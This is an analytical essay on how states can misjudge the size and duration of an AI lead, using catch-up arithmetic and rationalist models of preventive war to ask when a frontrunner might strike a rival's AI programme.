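# Misjudging the size and duration of an AI lead

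## What an AI lead is and how it can be misjudged

A state leads in artificial intelligence (AI) when its AI systems are the most capable in the world. That state is the frontrunner, and any state behind it is a rival, whether or not the rival is catching up. The current frontrunner is the United States, and its main rival is China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

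Governments already act on their beliefs about this lead. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington could hold useful talks on AI with Beijing because the United States was ahead, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. He doubted that the talks would be the same if China were as far ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urges American policymakers to use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how they might step in to keep China from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Any decision to intervene would also rest on an estimate of how far ahead the United States is and how long it will stay there, and either part could be wrong.

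### Size and duration

The size of an AI lead is how much more capable the frontrunner's systems are than its rival's now, and the duration is how long the rival will take to catch up. People conflate the two in everyday talk of being "a year ahead".

The size of an AI lead can be measured in several units. One is points on an index, such as Epoch AI's, which combines scores on many standard tests into a single scale. Another is months behind, meaning how long ago the frontrunner had the capability that the rival has now. To calculate this for a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available, finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, and counts the time since then. Although the unit is time, this measures the size of the lead and doesn't forecast how long it will last.

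The choice of measure affects how large a lead looks. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, which sounds much smaller than a seven-month lead. A single figure also hides differences between fields, so governments test some fields separately. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American AI testing institutes found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, performed well below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks.

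A third way to express the size of a lead is by its military effect, which may be small or absent even for the state with the best models. CNAS argues that AGI would not by itself give a state geopolitical dominance, because the state would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. The Cipher Brief argues more bluntly that a lead of a few months in models has almost no military meaning, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the outlet that a three-month gap can disappear quickly if the other side is better at using AI in operations. This argument is more convincing for drones and command systems, which need procurement and training, than for cyber operations, where a model could be useful soon after its developers finish it.

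### The arithmetic of catching up

Consider an illustration. A rival is 8 months behind, which is about where CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The other numbers are invented. Let *g* be the number of months behind, and let *r* be the rival's pace as a multiple of the frontrunner's. In each calendar month the frontrunner advances by one month's worth of its own progress and the rival advances by *r*, so the gap closes by *r* − 1. The lead duration *T* is therefore:

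*T* = *g* / (*r* − 1)

If the rival moves at the frontrunner's pace (*r* = 1), it stays 8 months behind indefinitely. At 1.5 times that pace, it catches up in 16 months, and at 1.25 times, it takes 32 months.

A rival that is "8 months behind" will not necessarily catch up in 8 months. It would if it moved at twice the frontrunner's pace, or if the frontrunner stopped and the rival continued at the frontrunner's old pace. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect the lead to last 8 months.

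In this formula, the estimated duration is more sensitive to errors in either side's pace than to errors in the gap. Lowering the rival's pace from 1.5 to 1.25 times the frontrunner's, a cut of one sixth, doubles the estimate from 16 months to 32. Mistaking an 8-month gap for 6 or 10 months changes the estimate by a quarter, to 12 or 20 months. Pace matters more because a modest error in either speed is a large error in the small difference between them. The effect grows as the speeds approach each other. At 1.1 times the frontrunner's pace, the same rival needs 80 months to catch up.

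Pace is also the harder quantity to observe, because nobody can test next year's models yet. Outsiders can test models that are already available to them, such as open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters so that others can run them. An estimate of pace has to include the chips, money and methods that the rival will have, as well as the frontrunner's future progress.

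Assuming that a rival catches up at a constant pace is also a simplification. Some catching up comes from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival that relies on distillation may advance quickly while there is a better model to learn from, then slow down as it nears the leader. Its gap would shrink to a few months and stay there. An observer who extrapolated from the early pace would wrongly predict that the rival would overtake the leader.

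### Four errors

Overrating a lead means believing it is larger or longer than it is, and underrating it means believing it is smaller or shorter. Since size and duration can each be overrated or underrated, there are four possible errors. The table uses the same example of a rival that is actually 8 months behind and will catch up in 16 months.

| Error | The frontrunner's belief | The truth |
|---|---|---|
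| Overrating size | The rival is 12 months behind | 8 months behind |
| Underrating size | The rival is 4 months behind | 8 months behind |
| Overrating duration | The rival will draw level in 32 months | 16 months |
| Underrating duration | The rival will draw level in 8 months | 16 months |

An error about size normally causes an error about duration, since *g* is in the formula, but a second error can cancel it out. A frontrunner that believes the rival is 12 months behind and moving at 1.75 times its own pace is wrong about both, but its estimate of the duration, 16 months, is correct. Errors can also run in opposite directions. If the same frontrunner believes that the rival is 12 months behind and moving at twice its pace, it expects to lose its lead in 12 months, so it overestimates the size of the lead and underestimates the duration. Saying only that a state "overestimates its lead"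 doesn't distinguish a government that thinks it is far ahead but will soon be caught from one that thinks it is far ahead and secure.

The rival can misjudge the same lead in the same four ways. It knows its own systems well but must estimate the frontrunner's. Epoch AI notes in a comparison of open-weight and closed models that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A rival that compares itself with publicly released models may therefore underestimate the size of the lead. The frontrunner may not see all of the rival's models either. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest. The two sides' errors may also differ, so the frontrunner may expect to lose its lead within a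 year while the rival believes it has no hope of catching up.

### Bias and uncertainty

Uncertainty about a lead is different from bias. An intelligence agency that judges a rival to be eight months behind, give or take three, is uncertain, but its estimates may still be right on average over many such judgments. Estimates are biased if they consistently fall on the same side of the truth, however narrow their stated range.

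Epoch AI's comparison has both problems. It found that over the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 index points behind the best closed ones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The interval reflects uncertainty, and more test results of the same kind would narrow it. Epoch AI also gives two reasons why its figure may understate the true gap. Closed laboratories withhold models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Both push the estimate down, and more public tests would not correct either of them. Perez's remark about hidden Chinese models concerns only uncertainty, because he does not claim to know in which direction the public figures are wrong.

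When a frontrunner is unsure how fast a rival is moving, the expected duration of its lead is longer than the rival's average pace suggests. Suppose the frontrunner thinks a rival 8 months behind is equally likely to be moving at 1.25 or 1.75 times its own pace. At the average of the two, 1.5, the rival would catch up in 16 months. But it would take 32 months at the slower pace and a little under 11 at the faster one, for an average of about 21. The slower pace adds far more time than the faster pace removes, so even an unbiased estimate of pace leaves a lopsided range of durations, with a long tail of cases in which the lead lasts for years.

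One surprise therefore does not prove bias. If a rival releases a model months before an agency expected it, the agency may have been biased, or it may have honestly given a wide range of dates, with the release falling near the early end. Telling which requires comparing a series of the agency's estimates with what actually happened.

### Attacks on a rival's programme

A frontrunner that expects to lose its lead can try to speed up its own development, slow the rival by withholding chips, negotiate, or attack. An attack is preventive if a state makes it to stop a rival from growing stronger later, and preemptive if the state believes the other side is about to attack, though the terms are often used interchangeably. A government that bombs data centres because it expects the rival to draw level in two years is acting preventively. If it disables the rival's systems because it believes a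 cyberattack is coming this week, it is acting preemptively. Beliefs about how long a lead will last directly affect decisions about preventive attack. Preemptive attack depends on warning that the other side is about to attack, and a state can receive such a warning, true or false, at any point in the AI race.

A disarming strike is a cyber or physical attack that aims to destroy or cripple a rival's AI programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a range of methods, from covert operations that degrade training runs (the long computations that produce a model) to cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The paper is mainly concerned with attacks on the frontrunner by its rivals. It argues that states will sabotage any rival whose AI project threatens to give it dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter such projects, an arrangement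 it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A frontrunner could use the same methods against its rivals.

In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The damaged sites were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Data centres are easy to disable because they depend on exposed cooling units, generators and turbines. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who pointed out that losing some of the cooling units can take a whole site out of service.

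Disabling a building may not end a rival's programme, however, because copies of the trained model can survive elsewhere, as can the researchers and what they know. In most cases an attack would only delay the rival, and the catch-up formula gives an idea of how long. If a strike completely halts the earlier example's rival, which is 8 months behind and moving at 1.5 times the frontrunner's pace, for six months, the gap grows to 14 months. When the rival resumes its old pace, it needs another 28 months to close the gap. It draws level 34 months after the strike instead of 16, so a six-month halt delays it by 18 months. This calculation favours the attacker, since it assumes that the rival neither retaliates nor responds by investing more. It also depends on an uncertain estimate of the rival's pace. If the rival had really been moving at the frontrunner's pace, it would never have caught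 up, and the attack would not have been needed to preserve the lead.

### Two questions

Misjudging an AI lead raises two questions: how well states can estimate a rival's AI progress, and whether a frontrunner that overrates or underrates its lead becomes more or less likely to attack the rival's programme. The evidence on the second question is indirect, because no frontrunner is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to keep its lead.

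Formal theory can show what a calculating state would do with a given false belief, but not how often states hold such beliefs. Archives can help with that, because governments spent decades estimating each other's nuclear programmes and missile forces, and historians can now compare many of those estimates with the truth. Some were very wrong. In the late 1950s, for example, many Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet advantage that did not exist. The evidence on AI itself includes measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models, and the occasions in 2025 and 2026 when a Chinese release surprised American observers. Researchers come closest to observing the decision to attack in war games and experiments, where they can change what the players believe and watch what they do, although the players know that nobody will die.

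## Theory: how a frontrunner's error changes its decision to strike

Attacking a rival's AI programme would bring losses and risks, so a government would consider it only if it expected something worse from leaving the programme alone. Political scientists usually explain that expectation by the commitment problem: a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so other states cannot rely on a bargain made today. How much a frontrunner fears its rival, and whether it expects force to help, therefore depends on its estimate of its lead.

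### The commitment problem

War destroys part of what two states are disputing, so some division of it should leave both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, which makes war between rational states a puzzle. His two main explanations are private information and commitment problems. With private information, each state may hide or exaggerate its strength, so the other misjudges what it would accept. In a commitment problem, both sides know of a settlement they would prefer to war but cannot rely on each other to keep it.

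*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) restates Fearon's model of preventive war. As an invented example, suppose the frontrunner has a 70% chance of winning a war today, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the stake. The frontrunner can then expect 70% of the remaining 80%, or 56% of the original stake, from a war now, and the rival can expect 24%. A permanent split of 65 to 35 would be better for both. But suppose the rival's chance of winning will soon rise from 30% to 60%. The rival could then expect 48% from a war and would no longer accept 35%, which leaves the frontrunner with at most 52%. Since 52 is less than 56, a sufficiently patient frontrunner fights now, even if the rival offers it the whole stake until the shift.

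If the rival's chance of winning will rise by Δ, and war destroys a share *d* of the stake, a patient frontrunner prefers to fight when:

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

In the example, what the rival could secure by force increases by 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. This is more than the bargaining surplus of 0.2, which is what remains of the stake once each side has received what it could get from a war. Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than this surplus from one round to the next. The same 30-point rise therefore need not lead to war if it is spread over several rounds.

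In this account the frontrunner fights because it dislikes the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Both models assume that the two sides know exactly how power will shift, but a frontrunner in an AI race can only estimate how far ahead it is and how long its lead will last.

### A single decision to strike

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. A frontrunner decides once whether to launch a disarming strike on its rival's AI programme. The strike causes a loss *C* whether or not it succeeds, from spent weapons, exposed cyber tools and diplomatic damage. It succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the frontrunner suffers a further loss *R*, mainly from retaliation. If the frontrunner doesn't strike, or its strike fails, the rival catches up in time to do harm *H* with probability *q*.

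A frontrunner that waits expects to lose *qH*. One that strikes expects to lose *C* + (1 − *p*)(*R* + *qH*), because after a failed strike it faces both the retaliation and the original danger. Striking is better when:

*pqH* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*R*

The left side is the harm that the strike can be expected to prevent, and the right side is its expected cost.

A larger lead raises *p*, since a frontrunner with much better AI should find it easier to penetrate the rival's systems and protect its own. This is more plausible for cyber operations than for missile strikes on data centres, whose success depends mostly on the missiles. A shorter lead raises *q*, because the rival has more time at the frontrunner's level to do harm. A higher estimate of *p* or *q* makes a strike look better whatever the other values are, so a frontrunner is more inclined to attack if it overestimates the size of its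 lead or underestimates how long it will last.

Suppose *C* is 10, *R* is 60 and *H* is 100, and the true values of *p* and *q* are 0.55 and 0.5. The average loss is 50 from waiting and 59.5 from striking, so the frontrunner should wait. The table gives the losses it expects under different beliefs.

| Belief about the lead | *p* | *q* | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from striking | Choice |
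|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.55 | 0.5 | 50 | 59.5 | Wait |
| Overrates size only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 50 | 43 | Strike |
| Underrates duration only | 0.55 | 0.8 | 80 | 73 | Strike |
| Overrates size and duration | 0.7 | 0.25 | 25 | 35.5 | Wait |
| Underrates size and duration | 0.4 | 0.8 | 80 | 94 | Wait |
| Overrates size, underrates duration | 0.7 | 0.8 | 80 | 52 | Strike |
| Underrates size, overrates duration | 0.4 | 0.25 | 25 | 61 | Wait |

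The dangerous belief is that the frontrunner is far ahead but won't be for long. Either half of that belief is enough to cause a strike in this example, because it makes striking appear better than waiting by 7. Both halves together raise that apparent advantage to 28. A frontrunner that overestimates both the size and the duration of its lead feels able to strike but sees little need to. If it underestimates both, it sees the need but doubts that a strike would work.

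Doubt about success deters a strike particularly strongly. Under these assumptions, a frontrunner that puts its chance of success below about 44% will not strike, even if it is certain that the rival will catch up and do harm. Errors can also prevent a strike that would have paid off. If the true chance of success were 70% and the true chance of the rival catching up and doing harm were 50%, a frontrunner that put its chance of success at only 60% would wait and lose 7 more on average than if it had struck.

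An error about size usually carries over into duration. A frontrunner that overrates the gap but judges the rival's pace correctly therefore overrates both, and in the table it waits. It reaches the dangerous belief only if it also overrates the rival's pace. But a frontrunner that overrates its lead so much that it puts *p* at 0.9 will still strike, even if it lowers *q* to 0.4.

The commitment problem concerns *H*, the harm the rival would do after catching up. When the frontrunner overrates only the size of its lead, a strike looks worthwhile as long as *H* is more than 80. A rival that could guarantee to do less harm than that would remove the reason to attack it, so it would have a strong incentive to offer such a guarantee. But the frontrunner knows that the rival will be stronger when the time comes to honour the guarantee, and so has reason to doubt it.

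The model assumes that the government is one careful decision-maker that compares average losses, and that a strike either succeeds completely or fails completely. In reality, most strikes would only delay the rival, which makes them less attractive. The model also counts only the frontrunner's losses, so a strike that reduces those losses may still be illegal or kill people elsewhere. Finally, it leaves out the cost of staying ahead. Powell describes a separate cause of war, in which a state attacks because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. For that reason, a frontrunner that expects a long and expensive race might be more inclined to attack, even if it does not expect to lose its lead soon.

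### When the frontrunner is unsure

Each belief in the table is a single pair of numbers, but a realistic intelligence estimate is a range. Replacing the range with its average can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose *H* is 200 and the frontrunner thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, the rival is far behind and slow, so a strike would succeed with probability 0.8, and without a strike the rival would catch up and do harm with probability 0.2. In the other, the rival is close and fast, and these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, respectively.

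In both situations, the strike prevents an expected harm of 0.8 × 0.2 × 200 = 32. Its expected cost is 40, so the frontrunner should wait. If the frontrunner instead uses the averages of *p* and *q*, which are both 0.5, it calculates a prevented harm of 50 at the same expected cost, and attacks. Using the averages exaggerates the benefit because a strike is most likely to work when the rival was unlikely to catch up anyway.

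Using averages can also lead the frontrunner to wait when the full calculation favours a strike. Suppose the frontrunner cannot tell whether it is far ahead of a rival that is catching up fast (0.8 for both) or barely ahead of one that has stalled (0.2 for both). The averages are again 0.5, but the strike now prevents an expected harm of 68. If *H* were 150 instead of 200, using the averages would give 37.5, which is below 40 and favours waiting, while the full calculation would give 51, which favours a strike.

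The effect of uncertainty on the decision to strike depends on whether larger leads tend to last longer. They do if the frontrunner knows the rival's pace but not the gap, because a bigger gap takes longer to close, and uncertainty then favors waiting. If only the pace is uncertain, the frontrunner can decide correctly using the lead's average size and duration. Distillation could produce the more dangerous pattern, in which larger leads tend to be shorter, because it may help a rival most when the rival is far behind.

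A government that is unsure of its lead has more reason to wait in some cases and more reason to strike in others, depending on which situations it cannot tell apart. Two chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), produced by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania with the RAND Corporation, disagree about the effect of uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states could miscalculate because they do not know what their rivals can do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that uncertainty about the extent and durability of a lead will reduce the incentive for dramatic action.

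### Waiting as an option

In practice, a frontrunner that does not strike this year can still strike next year, which changes the comparison. Suppose again that *H* = 100, and that a frontrunner thinks a strike has a 0.7 chance of success. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival will catch up and do harm this year and, if that does not happen, a 50% chance that it will happen later. The frontrunner's expected loss is 44.5 if it strikes now and 55 if it never strikes. If these were the only choices, it would strike.

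But suppose the frontrunner expects its lead to grow over the year, raising the chance of success to 0.85. Waiting a year and then striking gives an average loss of about 34, including the 10% risk, so it should wait. A much smaller improvement would be enough, since waiting is better whenever next year's chance of success is above about 0.74. If it expects the chance to stay at 0.7, waiting gives an average loss of about 49, so it should strike now. The case for striking now is stronger if it expects its lead to shrink.

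A frontrunner that measures its current lead correctly can still make the wrong decision about striking if it misjudges how the lead will change. A government that wrongly expects its lead to grow will keep postponing a strike and may later find the rival too strong. One that wrongly believes its lead has peaked will feel it must strike now or lose the chance, and may attack a rival it could safely have watched for another year. If the lead is still growing, the frontrunner may not need to strike at all, because it will learn more about the rival's pace before it has to decide.

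If the rival is slowly winning the race, the frontrunner's ability to strike, *p*, falls as its need to strike, *q*, rises. Early on, *p* might be 0.8 and *q* only 0.2, so there is little reason to attack. Later they might be 0.7 and 0.5, which makes a strike worthwhile. Later still, at 0.4 and 0.8, the need is greater but the frontrunner is no longer able to strike effectively. The frontrunner therefore has the most reason to strike in the middle stage, and if it misjudges how long its lead will last, it can mistake an early or late stage for the middle one.

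### Models of weapons programmes

The closest published work concerns nuclear weapons and other arms. In the model of Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, one state has a new military technology and a second is trying to acquire it. In each round of bargaining the second state succeeds with some probability λ, which neither side controls. If it succeeds, power shifts in its favour. Until then the most it can offer for peace is the entire stake, round after round. Rearranged, their condition for war is:

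[δ/(1 − δ)] λ [(*P*₁ − *P*₂) − (*c*₁ + *c*₂)] > 1 − *P*₁ + *c*₁

*P*₁ is the leader's chance of winning a war while it alone has the technology, and *P*₂ is its chance once both have it. War costs the leader *c*₁ and the rival *c*₂ in each round, and δ is how much the states value the next round relative to this one. The left side is the long-run advantage of preventing the shift, weighted by how likely the shift is. The right side is what the leader gives up this round by fighting instead of accepting the entire stake. A shift in power smaller than the total cost of war never causes an attack, and even a very large shift doesn't cause one if the leader thinks it is unlikely to happen soon.

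In an invented example of this model, a round is a year, δ is 0.9, *P*₁ is 0.9, *P*₂ is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.15. The leader attacks if it believes the rival has more than about a 28% chance of success each year. If the true chance is 35% and the leader puts it at 20%, it expects to keep its monopoly for five years instead of about three, so it waits, although it would attack if it knew the true chance. If it overrates its own advantage, putting *P*₁ at 0.95, the threshold drops to about 15%, and it attacks a rival whose yearly chance is only 20%. Overrating the lead's duration thus discourages an attack, while overrating its size encourages one, as in the one-shot model, even though Bas and Coe's states bargain over many rounds.

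Bas and Coe then let λ rise over time, as it would when a weapons programme progresses. The leader has more reason to attack each year, but it may put off war and its losses until the rival seems close to success. During that delay the rival may "get lucky" and finish early. Bas and Coe suggest that this happened when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, years before American analysts thought likely. On their account, American overestimates of how long the monopoly would last helped to prevent an attack. They acknowledge that the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the losses from war would have been too great, and that they cannot use their model to tell which is right.

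Vague estimates encourage the leader to wait in this model too. If the leader can observe every step of the rival's progress, it knows when the rival is about to succeed, which is when its incentive to attack is strongest. A leader that sees nothing knows only that the rival could succeed in any of many years, so no single year looks urgent. The rival therefore has a reason to hide its progress.

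In Bas and Coe's nuclear model, the leader keeps its full advantage until the rival acquires the technology, so waiting until the last moment does not weaken the leader's attack. An AI lead, however, can shrink month by month, and a government that waits until the danger is imminent might find that its chance of a successful strike has already fallen. This makes an early attack more tempting than the nuclear models imply, provided that a strike depends on the AI lead at all.

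A state can misjudge a rival's progress even when its intelligence agency is unbiased. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state developing nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its progress. Without an agreement, the observing state waits until success seems imminent and then attacks. The result can be a surprise acquisition, a crisis over suspected progress or possibly a "mistaken" war, depending largely on chance.

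Suppose a rival has a 30% chance each year of passing the first of two hurdles and, from the following year, a 10% chance each year of passing the second, which would become public. After one year without news, the chance that it has passed the first hurdle is 30%. After five years without news, it is 79%. If the frontrunner attacks at that point, about one time in five it will hit a programme that has not passed the first hurdle. The attack would then look like the result of an exaggerated estimate, even though the estimate was unbiased and the frontrunner had reasoned correctly from what it knew.

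*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) considers a different uncertainty, about whether the other side has started to build up its power at all. When both sides can see the decision to invest, peace prevails, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment that would cause a large and rapid shift in power. When a state can invest unseen, it may be tempted to present its new strength as an accomplished fact. Its adversaries anticipate this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that such wars become more likely as they become more effective.

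A frontrunner that overestimates the size of its lead would decide as if its attack were more effective, because it would think a strike more likely to succeed. In the one-shot example, raising the believed chance of success from 0.55 to 0.7 lowers the minimum *q* at which a strike is worthwhile from 0.67 to 0.4, so the frontrunner would strike on weaker evidence of danger.

Bas and Coe's version of the problem usually fits AI better. The United States and China each know that the other has a large AI programme, so they are mainly uncertain about its progress. But a government could still hide a decision to build a new computing cluster or to put an existing one to military use, and Debs and Monteiro's argument would apply in that case.

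Neither a one-shot strike nor an unlimited wait allows for an agreement. In work on nuclear proliferation, Bas and Coe find that states can reach a deal to stop a weapons programme only if damaging conflict would follow without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or close to success, and least likely in between. Later deals have to be more generous, and a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and carry on with its programme. A frontrunner that overestimates how long its lead will last may mistake a rival's late programme, which it would have to offer more to stop, for an early one that it could discourage.

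These models do not establish whether leaders weigh costs and probabilities even roughly this way. Bas and Coe's 2012 model also rules out lasting arms control and assumes that the leading state cannot offset the shift by building more arms. A frontrunner in AI may have more ways to respond short of an attack.

### Attacks on AI programmes

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI, examining three scenarios with a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war. They judge that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. They give no probability that readers could test against events. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from Fearon's commitment problem and reaches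 the gloomier conclusion that there is a significant risk of war in the lead-up to one state developing superintelligence.

There are good reasons to think a monopoly is the more dangerous case. A state that already has AGI may have better means of attack than one trying to catch up, which raises *p*. It also knows more about what it stands to lose. Bas and Coe argue that states tend to be unsure of a new technology's effects before anyone has it, and so have less reason to fight over it, but once one side has it, both can see what it does. They allow for war earlier if the technology's effects are already clear and would favour one side. A frontrunner that can see AGI coming and expects it to be decisive could therefore feel the same pressure before its monopoly begins.

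Whether AGI would be decisive is disputed, and an error about that changes *H*. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is that even a much weaker state can destroy some of an attacker's cities. To escape this threat, a state would need either a near-perfect defence or a first strike that reliably destroyed all of its opponent's nuclear weapons. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that no one can test beforehand, and the opponent could respond with decoys, mobile launchers, isolated communications or smuggled bombs. Fearon concludes that AGI would give a state only limited power to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent.

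If Fearon is right, being overtaken would do less harm than many governments fear. A failed attack on a nuclear-armed rival would also badly hurt the attacker, because the rival could still retaliate. In the case where the frontrunner overrates only the size of its lead, either lowering *H* from 100 to 70 or raising *R* from 60 to 90 is enough to make it wait. Both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, so the argument applies to their rivalry in particular.

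Fearon's doubts about a nuclear first strike apply only partly to a strike on an AI programme, because disabling some data centres is much simpler than finding every missile submarine. His point about testing still applies to a strike that has to disable every important site at once, since the frontrunner would have no record of similar operations on which to base its estimate of success. He also notes that when both sides can penetrate each other's computer systems, each has reason to doubt that its own complex operations will work. That doubt could slightly favour peace by discouraging overconfidence in *p*.

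Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume argues that the risk of attack depends less on how close anyone is to AGI than on what decision-makers believe about it and its consequences. A leader who rejected Fearon's analysis could still attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage that was never available. Mueller identifies preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. He says it could appeal to a state that is losing the race, and also to one that already has AGI and wants to protect its advantage. He adds that for a motive to lead to war, deterrence must also fail, and that states have usually managed to deter major wars, even between bitter rivals.

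Mueller groups the ways of averting an attack into three strategies, each of which changes a different part of the strike condition. Hardened sites, concealment and spare capacity lower *p*. Threats of retaliation raise *C* and *R*. Reassurance and shared benefits lower *H* by making the rival's success less alarming. The strategies can conflict, since a state that protects its AI programme thoroughly cannot also reassure its opponents by leaving it vulnerable. Correcting the frontrunner's estimate of its lead would also help prevent an attack, but only if the error had made it more inclined to strike.

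Deterrence is weaker against small, deniable attacks. Mueller points out that an attacker with little to lose has little reason to hold back, even when success is very unlikely. Suppose a covert cyber operation has a *C* of 1 and an *R* of 5, with *q* at its original 0.5 and *H* at 100. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 11%, so a frontrunner could badly underestimate its lead and still attack. But Mueller also notes that operations small enough to hide usually achieve less. If success prevented only a tenth of the harm, the operation would need a chance of success above 60%, and the frontrunner's estimate of the size of its lead would again affect whether it attacks.

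## Theory: what the rival believes, and whether better information makes conflict less likely

A frontrunner that wants something from its rival, such as a limit on the rival's largest computing clusters, can bargain or threaten before it considers a strike. The outcome then depends on the beliefs of both sides, because the rival uses its own estimate of the lead to decide whether to give way, hold firm or attack first.

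### When both sides expect to win

Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information, which allows two states to disagree about their relative strength. Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about which of them is stronger and by how much. Such disagreement is dangerous when both sides expect to do well, which is known as mutual optimism.

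Consider again a war that destroys a fifth of the stake and that the frontrunner has a 70% chance of winning. A frontrunner that overrates the size of its lead might put its chance at 80% and expect 64% of the original stake from fighting. A rival that underrates the lead might give itself a 50% chance and expect 40%. Together they would want at least 104% of the stake, so no division could satisfy both. If the frontrunner puts its own chance at *a*, the rival puts its own chance at *b*, and war destroys a share *d*, bargaining fails when:

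(*a* + *b*)(1 − *d*) > 1

When war destroys a fifth of the stake, a deal becomes impossible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125%, so they can be somewhat overconfident and still reach a deal. It also matters whether both sides make the same error. If the rival in this example had overrated the lead too, and given itself only a 20% chance, both sides would be wrong, but they could easily agree because together they would want just 80% of the stake.

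The frontrunner and its rival could in principle compare what they know, but a rival that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate, so the frontrunner discounts what it says even when it is true. Proving a claim can also weaken the side that makes it, since a state that reveals a secret way into the other side's networks gives the other side a chance to close it. In AI, a rival may also want to look weaker than it is. Jason Ross Arnold suggests in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that China might spread false information understating its progress to avoid sabotage. A rival could exaggerate its strength while bargaining and understate it when it fears attack, so a frontrunner can't adjust every claim in the same direction.

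Bargaining can fail even when the frontrunner's estimate is unbiased. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that the rival is weak and would accept 24% of the stake, and a 30% chance that the rival is strong and would insist on 40%. The frontrunner can safely take 60%, or it can demand 76% and fight if the rival refuses. Against the strong rival, it would win half the time and expect 40% of the stake. The tough demand is worth about 65% on average, so a frontrunner that cares only about the average makes it and accepts a 30% risk of war. It would choose the safe 60% if it thought the chance of a weak rival was below about 56%. A frontrunner that overrates its lead is more likely to think the rival is weak, and so to demand too much.

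Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, doubt that mutual optimism can explain war between rational states. If both sides are about to fight, each can see that the other is willing and should infer that the other has encouraging information of its own. Each should then become less confident, until at least one prefers to back out. Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar (2011) replied, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, that this argument depends on either side being able to secure peace by itself. In ordinary bargaining, both sides have to accept the same terms, so an optimistic rival can avoid war only by meeting the frontrunner's demand, which it thinks is too high.

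Fey and Ramsay's reasoning is even harder to apply to a covert strike, because the target doesn't see the attacker preparing to fight and so can't learn from it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. They also expect AI to make disagreement about relative strength more common, because AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and tests of it are imprecise. Both sides could therefore reasonably think they would win.

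### How the rival's errors matter

A rival that underrates the size of the lead will tend to refuse terms it should accept. A rival that overrates the lead may give way more easily, which makes conflict less likely, but only if it believes that giving way will keep it safe. If it thinks the frontrunner is strong enough to disarm it no matter what it concedes, it may decide to attack first.

Suppose that a disarming strike would destroy the rival's AI programme, and perhaps some of its nuclear forces, for a loss of 100, and that the rival could prevent this by attacking first, for a loss of 40. The rival attacks if it puts the chance of a disarming strike above 40%. Overestimating the frontrunner's lead can raise that estimate, because a frontrunner seems more likely to attempt a strike if it is more likely to succeed. The rival may attack even if its fear is unfounded, as some Soviet fears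 of an American first strike were. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed an adversary was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Arnold describes how the fear could spread. Each side expects the other to attack if it thinks a breakthrough is near, and each knows that the other reasons the same way, so both feel pressure to move first.

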